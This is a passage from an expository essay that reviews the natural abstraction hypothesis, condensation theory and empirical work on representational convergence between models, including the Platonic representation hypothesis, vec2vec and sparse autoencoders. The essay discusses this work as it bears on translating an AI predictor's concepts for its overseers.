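Lang, Chan and Jenner raised several objections to Wentworth's mathematics in 2023, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised some of the same ones independently. One objection was to the reliance on infinity in the telephone theorem, an earlier result describing which information survives as it passes along an endless chain of variables. Soares tried to apply the theorem to the concept of a window and found that it gave no useful result for a finite number of variables, although the world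 contains only finitely many windows. Lang, Chan and Jenner made a similar point about a rotating gear, whose speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 paper answers this objection with theorems that need only two observables and come with explicit error bounds. It also gives full proofs in place of what Lang, Chan and Jenner called rudimentary proof sketches.

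The 2025 paper doesn't answer their objection about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The side is not redundant in this description of the same system, because the distance reveals nothing about it.

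Wentworth replied that physics favours some divisions over others, because causes act locally, and that no sensible description would mix variables from distant places. A reviewer doubted this, since the centre of mass of many particles seems a reasonable variable. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on a way of dividing the observables and make identical predictions about them. Even slight differences in those predictions would cause further problems.

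Another objection is that the theorem guarantees that g exists without identifying it or limiting how complicated it is. Lang, Chan and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version of a message contains all the information in the original, so in the theorem's terms each is a function of the other, but someone who has only the scrambled version can't in practice read the message. Wentworth agreed with this criticism in 2023, but the 2025 theorems still deal only with information, not computation.

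One general way to compute g is to have Bob's model generate an example of X₁ from a value of Bob's latent, then apply Alice's function f₁ to that example. In the exact case, every example generated from the same value gives the same answer, so the method is correct, though it may be slow. Unfortunately, it is very similar to what the human simulator does.

The theorem offers little if the observables are just what the owner can see. A concept is then exactly natural only if the footage determines its value, in which case the owner could in principle work out the answer without a reporter. If a screen covers the camera, the footage doesn't determine where the diamond is. To help with ELK, the theorem would have to apply to observables that include things hidden from the owner, and the owner's model would have to make the same predictions about them as the predictor does.

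The theorem also doesn't establish that human concepts are natural latents, or that minds tend to form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that minds do tend to form them. A system that can pass only a little information from one stage of its reasoning to the next should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input should track whatever is redundant across many. Soares is more doubtful. He expects that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it notices.

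The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to a mind that ignores the connection between two parts of the world, because such a mind has no mediator between them. The concept of a diamond seems a better candidate for the guarantee than some others, because a diamond leaves evidence in many places. It is harder to name two parts of the world that would each reveal whether a proof is "easy to understand".

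### Condensation

A similar conclusion follows from Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which is about how to organise information so that it is easy to use. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk where a clerk looks up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible. If two answers rely on the same information, it should go in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk will sometimes fetch it twice.

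In the mathematical version, the questions are "given variables" and the notebooks are latents. The score for a set of given variables is the total entropy of the latents tagged with any of them, not counting information already in more widely tagged latents. This score is at least the joint entropy of the variables in the set, which is the number of bits needed to specify them together. In a perfect condensation, the score equals the joint entropy for every set.

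*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in which a coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen from two options, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. This takes four bits in all, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows how many bits a clerk reads under three ways of storing them.

| How the information is stored | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
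|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic tagged with all three words | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum possible | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the arrangement that gives the topic all three tags reaches the minimum every time. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same given variables must correspond. For any set of tags, the latents with at least those tags in one condensation, taken together, are a function of the latents with at least those tags in the other. If the scores are nearly perfect, the correspondence holds approximately.

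Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. In a perfect condensation, each latent must be recoverable from any one of the variables it helps explain, much as redundancy requires. A natural latent is the simple case where a single latent contains everything the observables share. Condensation can also handle many latents that each affect different groups of observables. This might help separate the diamond from the wall and the lighting, which Wentworth's 2022 method could not do.

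However, Eisenstat's correspondence requires both agents to organise their information well. Suppose that, in the gemstone case, Bob has memorised the left-hand photograph and stores only the right lamp separately. He must then read three bits to reconstruct the right-hand photograph, when two would be enough. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem still guarantees that Bob's latent determines the colour, but his poor score means that this is not a case of two perfect condensations. An AI developer who relied on condensation would therefore need some reason to think that training produces well-organised models.

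Demski (2026) notes in *Condensation and relevance* that condensation, like natural latents, starts by assuming that the agents agree on a few variables, so the example of the two particles is a problem for both theories. Condensation also ignores how much computation is needed, and some sets of variables have no good condensation, not even an approximate one. Kirchner adds that the theory provides no algorithm for finding a good condensation. Kirchner computed scores for features taken from small language models, but did not test whether two good condensations of the same data agree.

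*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) discusses cases where the correspondence is looser than one to one. For example, in a random walk, where a value goes up or down at random at each step, two agents might summarise the path by recording its position at different moments. Their individual records don't match, but a few of one agent's records together nearly determine each of the other's.

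A related difficulty is that the latents describing a picture can be hard to separate. One might describe roughly where a tree is and another the shape of a branch, but we may need to see the branch to judge the shape of the tree. Eisenstat sees reasons to think that the colours at different points in a visual scene, such as the vault owner's footage, will often not allow the kind of condensation for which the clearest agreement results hold.

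## Are natural abstractions relative to the observer's scale, interests and data?

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob share the same data, so their theorems do not establish whether minds with different senses or aims would form the same concepts. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that a concept's usefulness depends on what its user can measure and wants to know.

The critics may be right only in that different observers use different parts of a limited set of useful concepts. A translator would then find some human concepts missing from a model, but the ones it did find would match ours. The more serious possibility is that the world can be divided up in so many equally good ways that two observers would agree only by luck or because they were built alike.

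### What anyone can predict about a gas

Wentworth's favourite example is a box of gas, and *The Plan* (2025), a yearly research update, gives the boldest form of the argument. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion. Suppose each collision makes an error 100 times larger. An observer who starts with an error of one part in 10²⁰ then knows nothing useful about a molecule's motion after ten collisions, which take a few billionths of a second in ordinary air. The only information that survives is about what collisions can't change, which is the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. In an ideal gas, these determine the temperature and pressure. Wentworth concludes that this is true whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

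Wentworth and Lorell point out that chaos wipes out every connection between distant moments except the energy, and that the state at either moment is enough to calculate it. The energy is therefore a natural latent between those moments, just as the temperature is one between distant chunks of the gas.

But suppose an observer cares only about where one particular molecule is. Sorting the possible states of the gas by pressure is unrelated to sorting them by that molecule's position, so knowing the pressure doesn't tell us whether the molecule is on the left or the right. On this view, pressure seems natural to us because we are large and a change in pressure can kill us.

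Wentworth answers that this observer still has to predict the molecule's position from some information. After enough collisions, the best forecast is that the molecule could be anywhere in the box, and the usual summary already contains everything needed to make that forecast. If the observer wants to know only the tenth digit of the position, neither the summary nor any other information helps. So an observer with a strange interest can find the ordinary concepts useless and still have no better ones to use.

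This answer relies on the observer's measurements being imprecise. Wentworth accepts that observers with different senses can tell different states apart, and could therefore end up with different summaries. An observer with extraordinarily precise instruments would have a reason to track single molecules, but only briefly, because with the numbers above, measuring 100 times more precisely lets it track them through just one more collision.

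### Who chooses the question

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, work out which part of this depends on the observer and which part doesn't. The observer begins by choosing some quantities to measure and predict. Two histories of measurements, h and h′, belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything the observer might measure later:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

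Grouping histories in this way keeps everything that helps with prediction and discards the rest. Any other grouping that predicts equally well must make the same distinctions, though it may add unnecessary ones. So two observers who predict the same measurements as well as possible both have enough information to work out the causal state, whatever variables they use.

The senses limit which abstractions an observer can find less than one might expect, because observers can infer variables they can't measure. Someone who can see only the position of a steadily moving particle can't predict its next position from the current one alone. They also need the previous position, or the velocity, which they can work out from the two positions. Similarly, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on which fields it has been in before, and an observer who can't measure its magnetisation can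 work out an equivalent variable from that history. Observers can also discover that a distinction they have been drawing doesn't exist. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals are the same at both ends, so anyone who records which way they "point" will get random answers, and can drop the distinction without predicting any worse.

However, choosing different initial measurements will usually lead to different causal states. As Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has no preferred questions." A physicist studying how a fluid swirls needs its density at every place, while one who wants only the average density of the whole tank doesn't. Both descriptions are correct, and we can calculate the average from the local densities but not the other way round. The timing of the measurements matters too. If we measure the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, one measurement doesn't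 help us predict the next.

Some descriptions are still better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on taste, which is the share of their information that helps with prediction. Shalizi and Moore compare two descriptions of a cubic centimetre of argon. Specifying its energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of those (87%) help to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the state of every molecule takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of those help with prediction even a nanosecond ahead.

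Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in *Software in the natural world*. They look for large-scale descriptions that are self-contained, as software is. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing. Most ways of grouping a system's states fail this standard because what happens next depends on details the grouping leaves out. Rosas and colleagues show that the descriptions that meet it form a hierarchy, ordered by how much detail they keep.

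The hierarchy can branch, though. Suppose a computer runs two programs that never interact. Each program's state perfectly predicts its own future and reveals nothing about the other's. An observer interested in only one program has no reason to learn about the other, and no function would translate between that observer's concepts and those of someone studying the other program. But neither observer's choice of concepts is arbitrary, and if one became interested in the other's program, they would have to use the same variables the other already uses. The gas example fits this picture better than the view that any choice of concepts is as good as another.

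### Harwood's four conditions

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. They need similar sensors, surroundings, limits on memory and computing power, and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't learn "blue". Someone who has never come across a computer won't have a concept of a laptop. A tarantula couldn't form the concept of Bulgaria even if it were exposed to information about the country. People needed years of study to understand the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar.

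These examples show minds that lack a concept, which is compatible with a common stock of concepts. The bees provide some evidence for one, since people eventually worked out what the dance means. Harwood replies that people managed this only because they wanted to understand bees, so it is misleading to say that the two species "naturally" converge. A commenter adds that the distance at which bees switch from one dance to another may be peculiar to bees, as the metre is to us, but distance itself isn't peculiar to either.

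Harwood's main example is harder to explain away. It is a game on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. The player sees the whole board and can move a cursor one square at a time or flip the pixel under it. After a million steps the game gives a score, and the board resets to a random pattern. System A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. System B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square.

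With unlimited memory, either system could store a separate rule for each pixel and would need no concepts. If the training process penalises long programs, A should learn something like "if the pixel is in the top half and white, flip it", and B should learn a similar rule about the rim. The two systems have the same sensors, surroundings and limits but end up with different concepts. The table shows how the concepts overlap.

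| | Outer rim | Inner square |
|---|---|---|
| **Top half** | 10 pixels: A wants black, B wants white | 8 pixels: both want black |
| **Bottom half** | 10 pixels: both want white | 8 pixels: A wants white, B wants black |

Each half contains ten rim pixels and eight inner ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help us predict whether it is on the rim. A board that is perfect for A would earn 18 of the 36 possible points from B, the same as a random board would earn on average. If real concepts were like this, a translator could not use one set of concepts to infer anything about the other.

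But the game's environment lacks the structure that is supposed to produce convergence. The pixels on a fresh board are random and independent, so no part of the board helps predict any other part, and there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise. All the structure comes from the scoring rules. The example therefore shows that goals determine concepts when the environment has no structure of its own, which is much weaker than Harwood's conclusion.

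One commenter suggests putting both systems on the same board. A then has to predict what B will do, so A needs the concept of the rim as well. Now suppose an observer with no stake in either score sees only finished boards, half of them perfect for A and half perfect for B. The top left and top right corners are both black if A played and white if B did. The observer can therefore tell who played from either side of the board, and who played determines every pixel. This makes the player's identity an exact natural latent. Anyone who wants a short description of these boards has good reason to learn both systems' concepts, even without sharing the goals that shaped the boards.

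### Wentworth's reply

In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth accepts only one of the four conditions outright, that the minds must live in mostly the same environment. Different sensors make convergence harder but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but these became useful concepts once people were capable enough to detect them. Wentworth says that a standard way to prove the hypothesis false would be to find capable minds with different limits or goals that fail to converge, provided that their situation rewards fairly general abilities and they actually acquire them.

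Wentworth argues that each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A narrow or weak agent uses only some of them, and weak agents with similar sensors and goals tend to use similar subsets. A fully general agent needs nearly all of them, though it may learn some only when it needs them. An agent could avoid them by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but this would take exponentially more computation, so reasoning that is both correct and efficient has to use them.

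The argument for general abilities starts from the fact that agents often find out late what they need to do. In a game that doesn't reveal how to win until near the end, the best early strategy is to collect resources, gather information and build tools that would help with many possible endings. A player trained on games like this will learn many concepts that aren't part of its final goal, and will get good at learning new ones. Wentworth thinks people are already like this, and that if an AI came to care about some odd arrangement of molecules, we could therefore understand the concept once we paid attention to it.

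This last step seems too quick, because learning a concept from the world is different from recognising it inside another mind. The AI's goal for its molecules determines which regularities are relevant to it. A person inspecting the AI's activations doesn't know that goal, and the concept may depend on many simpler ones that the person also lacks. This difficulty matters less for the vault, where the owner asks only about the diamond.

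This argument depends heavily on natural abstractions being discrete, which nobody has proved. If concepts shaded into each other, two capable agents could find different sets of concepts that were both efficient and accurate. Eisenstat's random walk, which agents can record at different moments, looks like an example. The gas is a favourable case because it has only a few conserved quantities and nothing in between. *The Plan* itself lists large gaps in the theory. Natural latents describe what information matters at a distance, but they don't specify how a mind should represent it or what laws connect the resulting variables.

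Which concepts are easy to use also depends on the size of the mind. A commenter on *The Plan* points out that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C. The freezing point depends on so many molecules pulling on each other that a diagram of the causes would be unreadable, so chemists run a simulation instead. Another commenter thinks that good rules of thumb might at least explain why it isn't −108°C. A mind with a much larger working memory might have concepts that explain the two-degree difference. It could still have all of our concepts, but it might need them less.

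Harwood also complains that the hypothesis is hard to pin down, because its defenders accept each example of two systems with different concepts and then add another condition. With enough conditions, the hypothesis would be reduced to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts. Harwood asks for an example of a concept that survives any change of sensors, limits or goals. Commenters propose the counting numbers and distinctions like "full" and "empty". One also points out that deafblind people can learn to follow speech by feeling a speaker's face, and use much the same concepts as everyone else. This is good evidence that very different sensory input can lead to the same concepts, although deafblind people still have human brains and human teachers in common with everyone else.

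Harwood also suggests two ways forward. One, proposed by Alex Altair, who discussed the argument with Harwood, is to measure how much a goal has to change before an agent's concepts change substantially. If only extremely contrived goals lead to strange concepts, "natural" would have a clear meaning. The other is to prove that no agent can pursue a goal better than chance unless the goal can be stated in natural abstractions. In the gas, for example, an agent that wants the tenth digit of a molecule's position to be a 7 an hour from now can't do anything to bring that about, however clever it is. But a person who wants a particular photograph to stay on a particular wall can easily act on that goal, so a general theorem would need a broad notion of what is natural.

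### Physics at different scales

A more fundamental objection is that physics may not provide one best set of concepts, even for the gas. Physicists define entropy by counting the microscopic arrangements that fit a large-scale description. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and physicists have to divide them into small cells and count the cells instead. Classical physics doesn't determine how big the cells should be, so an observer has to choose.

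The choice of cell width is harmless. A gas of N molecules has 6N coordinates, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. Halving the cell width along every coordinate multiplies every count of cells by 2 to the power 6N. Entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the count, so every entropy rises by the same amount, and the differences between entropies, which determine which way heat flows, stay the same.

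Observers also choose which large-scale quantities to use, and their choice affects the result. But if the current values of those quantities aren't enough to predict their future values, the observer can tell that something is missing. Shalizi and Moore think it is absurd to treat entropy as only a measure of an observer's ignorance, because an ice cube melts no matter how much anyone knows about its molecules.

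Temperature raises a different difficulty, because no single microscopic property corresponds to it in every system. In a gas it reflects how fast the molecules move, but a box containing only radiation also has a temperature, and it has no molecules. Shalizi and Moore say that, as far as they know, nobody can explain why temperature is useful for describing nearly every kind of system. Someone looking for a model's concept of temperature would have to look for a variable that plays the right part in the model's predictions, because no one microscopic property would identify it.

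The theories that physicists use at different scales also don't always fit together. Ray optics treats light as straight lines, and works well when the wavelength is small compared with the objects involved. Sunlight reflected inside a coffee cup gathers along a bright curve on the coffee's surface, where ray optics predicts infinite brightness. Wave optics instead predicts narrow bands of light and dark, which become finer as the wavelength shrinks but never turn into something ray optics can describe. The philosopher Robert Batterman uses cases like this to argue that explaining what happens between two theories can require concepts that belong to neither. If physics is a patchwork of this kind, a mind that learned about the world at one scale might not reach the concepts of another just by refining its own.

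That is a good reason to doubt that one list of concepts suits every purpose, but it doesn't make the concepts arbitrary. Anyone who designs spectacles has reason to treat light as rays, and can work out where doing so will give the wrong answer. The vault's owner and the predictor both have to deal with things the size of a diamond, so the breakdown of Newton's physics near a black hole is irrelevant to both. The patchwork matters if the predictor works at a scale where the concepts of diamond and robber aren't useful for prediction, or if a translation is accurate except near the boundary where one description fails.

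### Models trained on human data

Human senses and interests shape the data that AI models learn from. Cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, at a frame rate that looks smooth to human eyes, and people point them at things they find interesting. Text covers what people wanted to write down. More data covers more of the world, but only as people and their instruments record it. Similarities between today's models, and between those models and us, may therefore come partly from shared data and not from the structure of the world.

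This affects how much we can infer from such similarities, but it helps translation. A predictor that learns from ordinary video and text has roughly our sensors and surroundings, which meets two of Harwood's conditions. It is trained to predict the data, and people's concepts help with that even when they are matters of convention. For example, the concept "kosher" would help a model predict what people write about food or buy in shops, although a mind with no interest in Jewish dietary law would have no reason to invent it. The model would learn the concept for the same reason that the observer of finished boards has to learn about the rim.

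We can expect such a model to share concepts with humans without believing that every possible mind would. But this expectation depends on how the model is trained. A model with far more memory than a person could add finer distinctions that human data supports but people never notice. If developers go on to train it mainly on its own experiments or on simulated data, the original reason to expect a match gets weaker. Its goals could also change. Anyone relying on the match would have to check it again as training continued, and how often would depend on how quickly new goals reshape concepts, which nobody has measured.

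### Models trained on data that people cannot perceive

Suppose the vault's predictor learns only from vibrations in the floor and the weight on the pedestal. The owner has never made predictions about either, so the theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't apply. The predictor may still learn about robbers, because their footsteps make a distinctive pattern that helps predict the next vibration. It will probably have no concept of a diamond. A piece of glass with the same weight would produce the same readings, so no function of those readings could tell the owner which is on the pedestal.

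The predictor's concepts in this case aren't arbitrary, and the owner could learn them. People understand thermal cameras, which turn infrared into visible colours, and an engineer could learn to read a chart of vibrations. But the data doesn't contain the distinction the owner cares about, so a better translator can't recover it.

Even when the data contains the distinction, the predictor may not represent it. Suppose the owner can tell from a video whether a visitor is carrying a bag, and that this could also be detected from the vibrations of the visitor's footsteps. "Carrying a bag" is then redundant across video and vibrations, as a natural latent has to be. But if the bag barely affects the next vibration, a predictor with limited memory may not represent it. Training the predictor on both kinds of data would make it more likely to keep the concept, because representing the bag would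 then help it predict the video from the vibrations.

A model trained on simulated proteins or on the movements of galaxies would have concepts further from ours. It would probably organise its data around energies or large-scale gravitational structure, and might have no concepts for everyday objects. Scientists already have concepts for much of this, and could probably learn more of the model's concepts by studying the same data. But they would need to do that before they could check a translation, and they couldn't rely on labels from people who recognise the answer on sight.

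## Do models and humans converge on the same concepts in practice?

Most experiments on convergence compare AI models with each other, because researchers can inspect both models. Far fewer compare models with people. Similarity between models is only indirect evidence about translation between models and people, since two models could share a concept that no person has.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

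*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained for different purposes and on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger models recover more of the reality behind them.

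A network turns each input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. We can't compare two networks' vectors number by number, because the seventh number in one list has no particular relation to the seventh in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network places close together. For each input i, they find its k nearest neighbours in network A and in network B, and count how many are the same:

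overlap = average over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared a vision model with a language model by giving the first 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the second their captions. The score is the average fraction of an item's 10 nearest neighbors that the two models share. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, and two identical ones would score 1.

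Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, near or far. Researchers therefore call CKA a global measure and neighbour overlap a local one.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models, but the overlap between language and vision reached only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

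They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. A network that learns this perfectly gives them the following similarity, apart from a constant:

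K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and either one identifies the event, then the probabilities are the same for pictures, captions and events. A vision network and a language network therefore end up with the same similarities.

This condition fails when a screen covers the vault's camera. Huh and colleagues accept that networks with different information can converge only on what their data have in common, so their argument gives no reason to expect agreement about facts missing from the observations.

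### The dispute over measurement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that large networks can look alike merely because they are large. One reason is that their vectors are long. With vectors of several thousand numbers and only about a thousand inputs, chance similarities don't cancel out, and the CKA of two unrelated networks is well above zero. The other reason is that large networks have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 24-layer networks give 576, so the larger pair has more chances to get a high score by chance alone.

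To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and recompute the highest score. After many shuffles, they find a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. If s is the real score, the calibrated score is:

s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, although the CKA correlation did not fall to zero.

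Even the agreement about neighbours may be shallow. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026) point out that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, two networks may choose the same neighbour only because there is nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model can match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while overlaps between two vision models or two language models remained between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the collection's size. They therefore think that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the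 details differently.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for a set of labelled photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100–250 words. At that length, they agreed on the overall order of distances only 51–58% as well as two good vision models did. Within a single category of photographs, the figure was 77–85%, so on this measure agreement doesn't simply decrease as the detail gets finer.

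They also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the newer models, those that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge were no longer more like vision models, although the trend partly continued for tests closer to plain text prediction.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global measures confuses scale with sensitivity to distance. Neighbour overlap, the local measure, records only which inputs are related, whereas CKA, the global one, also depends on how far apart they are. As a global measure that ignores distance, the paper used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The trees of vision and language models became more alike as the models grew, even after calibration. The paper then added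 a requirement that linked inputs be about equally far apart in both models, so that a 10% difference in distance cut a link's value to about 0.39. The local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%.

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to all of these papers in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They proved that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language trees shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats a local one. They also attributed at least part of the collapse in large collections to a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer to the input when there are millions to choose from, but the disagreement at close range is still real.

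They object mainly to the calibration. The threshold τ depends on the layer where chance similarity is highest, which may not be the layer where the real match is best. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model has 0.50 and 0.40. The larger model has the higher raw score, but its calibrated score is about 0.17, lower than the small model's 0.25.

Shi and colleagues measured how consistently CKA rises with size in four families of language models. In the table, 1 means that CKA always rose with size, and −1 means that it always fell.

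| Family | Before calibration | After calibrating the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated at a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The evidence on both sides is limited, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons each have only three model sizes. The results are also sensitive to preprocessing. Huh and colleagues cap extreme values before comparing vectors, and when Shi and colleagues skipped this step, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the model reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

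Vision models and language models differ in which things they place closer together. If they ordered the distances the same way, a single curve could convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves for 136 pairs of vision and language models, and a curve typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

None of these scores can show whether a model has a particular concept, because they average over everything in the vectors. Two models could agree perfectly on whether a picture contains a diamond and still get a low score because they arrange the pictures differently in every other respect. They could also get a high score even if one of them cannot tell a diamond from a good imitation, as long as that distinction affects very few pictures. The broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues found makes it more likely that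 a model separates diamonds from cars, but the vault's owner also needs it to separate diamonds from fakes.

### Shared data and shared design

Shared training data or a shared design could also produce these similarities. Koepke and colleagues think the broad agreement they found is to be expected when models train on overlapping internet data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

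*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained models averaged only 0.612. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared design and shared data. The comparison does show that a high CKA doesn't prove that concepts are shared. But it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion, because training may have replaced one source of similarity with another. Random networks might be alike because they pass their inputs through with little change, and trained networks because they have learned some of the same things.

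*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate meaning from association by comparing synonyms with words like "doctor" and "hospital", which often appear in the same texts but mean different things. Associated concepts formed clear clusters in three of the four models tested, while synonyms did so in only one. For most of these models, the similarity seems to depend more on which words occur together than on what they mean. The paper leaves this question open, and four models are too few to settle it.

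If models learn mainly from co-occurrence, they will represent "diamond" near "ring", "vault" and "theft". This would help someone find the part of a model that deals with diamonds, but it would help less in distinguishing "the diamond is in the vault" from "the guard says the diamond is in the vault", because the same words surround both.

There is also a philosophical objection to inferring shared concepts from shared structure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about, and connects this with the "disjunction problem". In a standard example, an animal's brain enters the same state when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow in the dark, so it is unclear whether the state represents "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". Similarly, two vision models might both have a variable that responds to diamonds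 and to good pictures of diamonds. The variables would match perfectly, but that wouldn't show that either one means "diamond". The paper suggests studying what a model uses a representation for, which similarity scores don't measure.

### Translation without a dictionary

A more demanding test is to translate between two models without knowing any matching pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector that captures its meaning. They gave their system, vec2vec, a million vectors from each of two models. The two sets were computed from different texts, so no vector in one set had a match in the other.

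Vec2vec learns one function that translates the first model's vectors into the second's, and another that translates back. A separate network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and vec2vec learns to make this as hard as possible. It also learns to recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and to keep texts as similar to each other as they were before translation. Translation failed completely when Jha and colleagues dropped either of these last two requirements.

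A translation passed the test if it was closer to the right vector than to any of the other 8,191 in a batch. Between models built on different underlying networks, 82–100% of translations passed. High scores mean less for some pairs built on the same kind of network, because those models were so alike that they needed no translation.

The translators were trained on questions and answers based on Wikipedia. On medical records, the success rate for translations between models built on different networks fell to between 1% and 60%. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Even so, the translated vectors often revealed which diseases a medical record mentioned, including some that never appeared in the training texts.

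This is much stronger evidence of shared structure than an overlap of 0.16, although all the models involved turn text into vectors. It also suggests a way to find a human concept in an unfamiliar model by translating its vectors into those of a model that people already understand. Jha and colleagues used this kind of translation to extract private information. For some pairs of models, a standard decoding tool recovered at least some content from 80% of a sample of company emails, using only the translated vectors.

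However, such a translation can reveal only what the familiar model can represent. If the vault's predictor has a variable for a kind of tampering that the familiar model cannot represent, the translation will lose it. Shared training data could also explain much of the success, because all the models learned from human writing and the two sets of test vectors came from the same source. The drop on medical records shows how much the result depends on familiar data. And the method needs many vectors from each side, which nobody can collect directly from a person's mind.

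### Finding the same features twice

To find one concept, researchers need to break a model's vectors into meaningful parts. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector h as a sum of directions e₁, e₂ and so on from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + z₃e₃ + …

Nearly all the numbers z are zero for any given input, so only a few directions, called features, are active. One feature might be active on legal citations and another on words like "often". Many researchers hoped that these features would be the model's own concepts.

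Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting values. They paired features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if both features pointed in nearly the same direction. For Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, 30% of 131,000 features were shared. For a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of the features found in one run appeared in no other. Overlap was higher for autoencoders with fewer features and for an older type of autoencoder.

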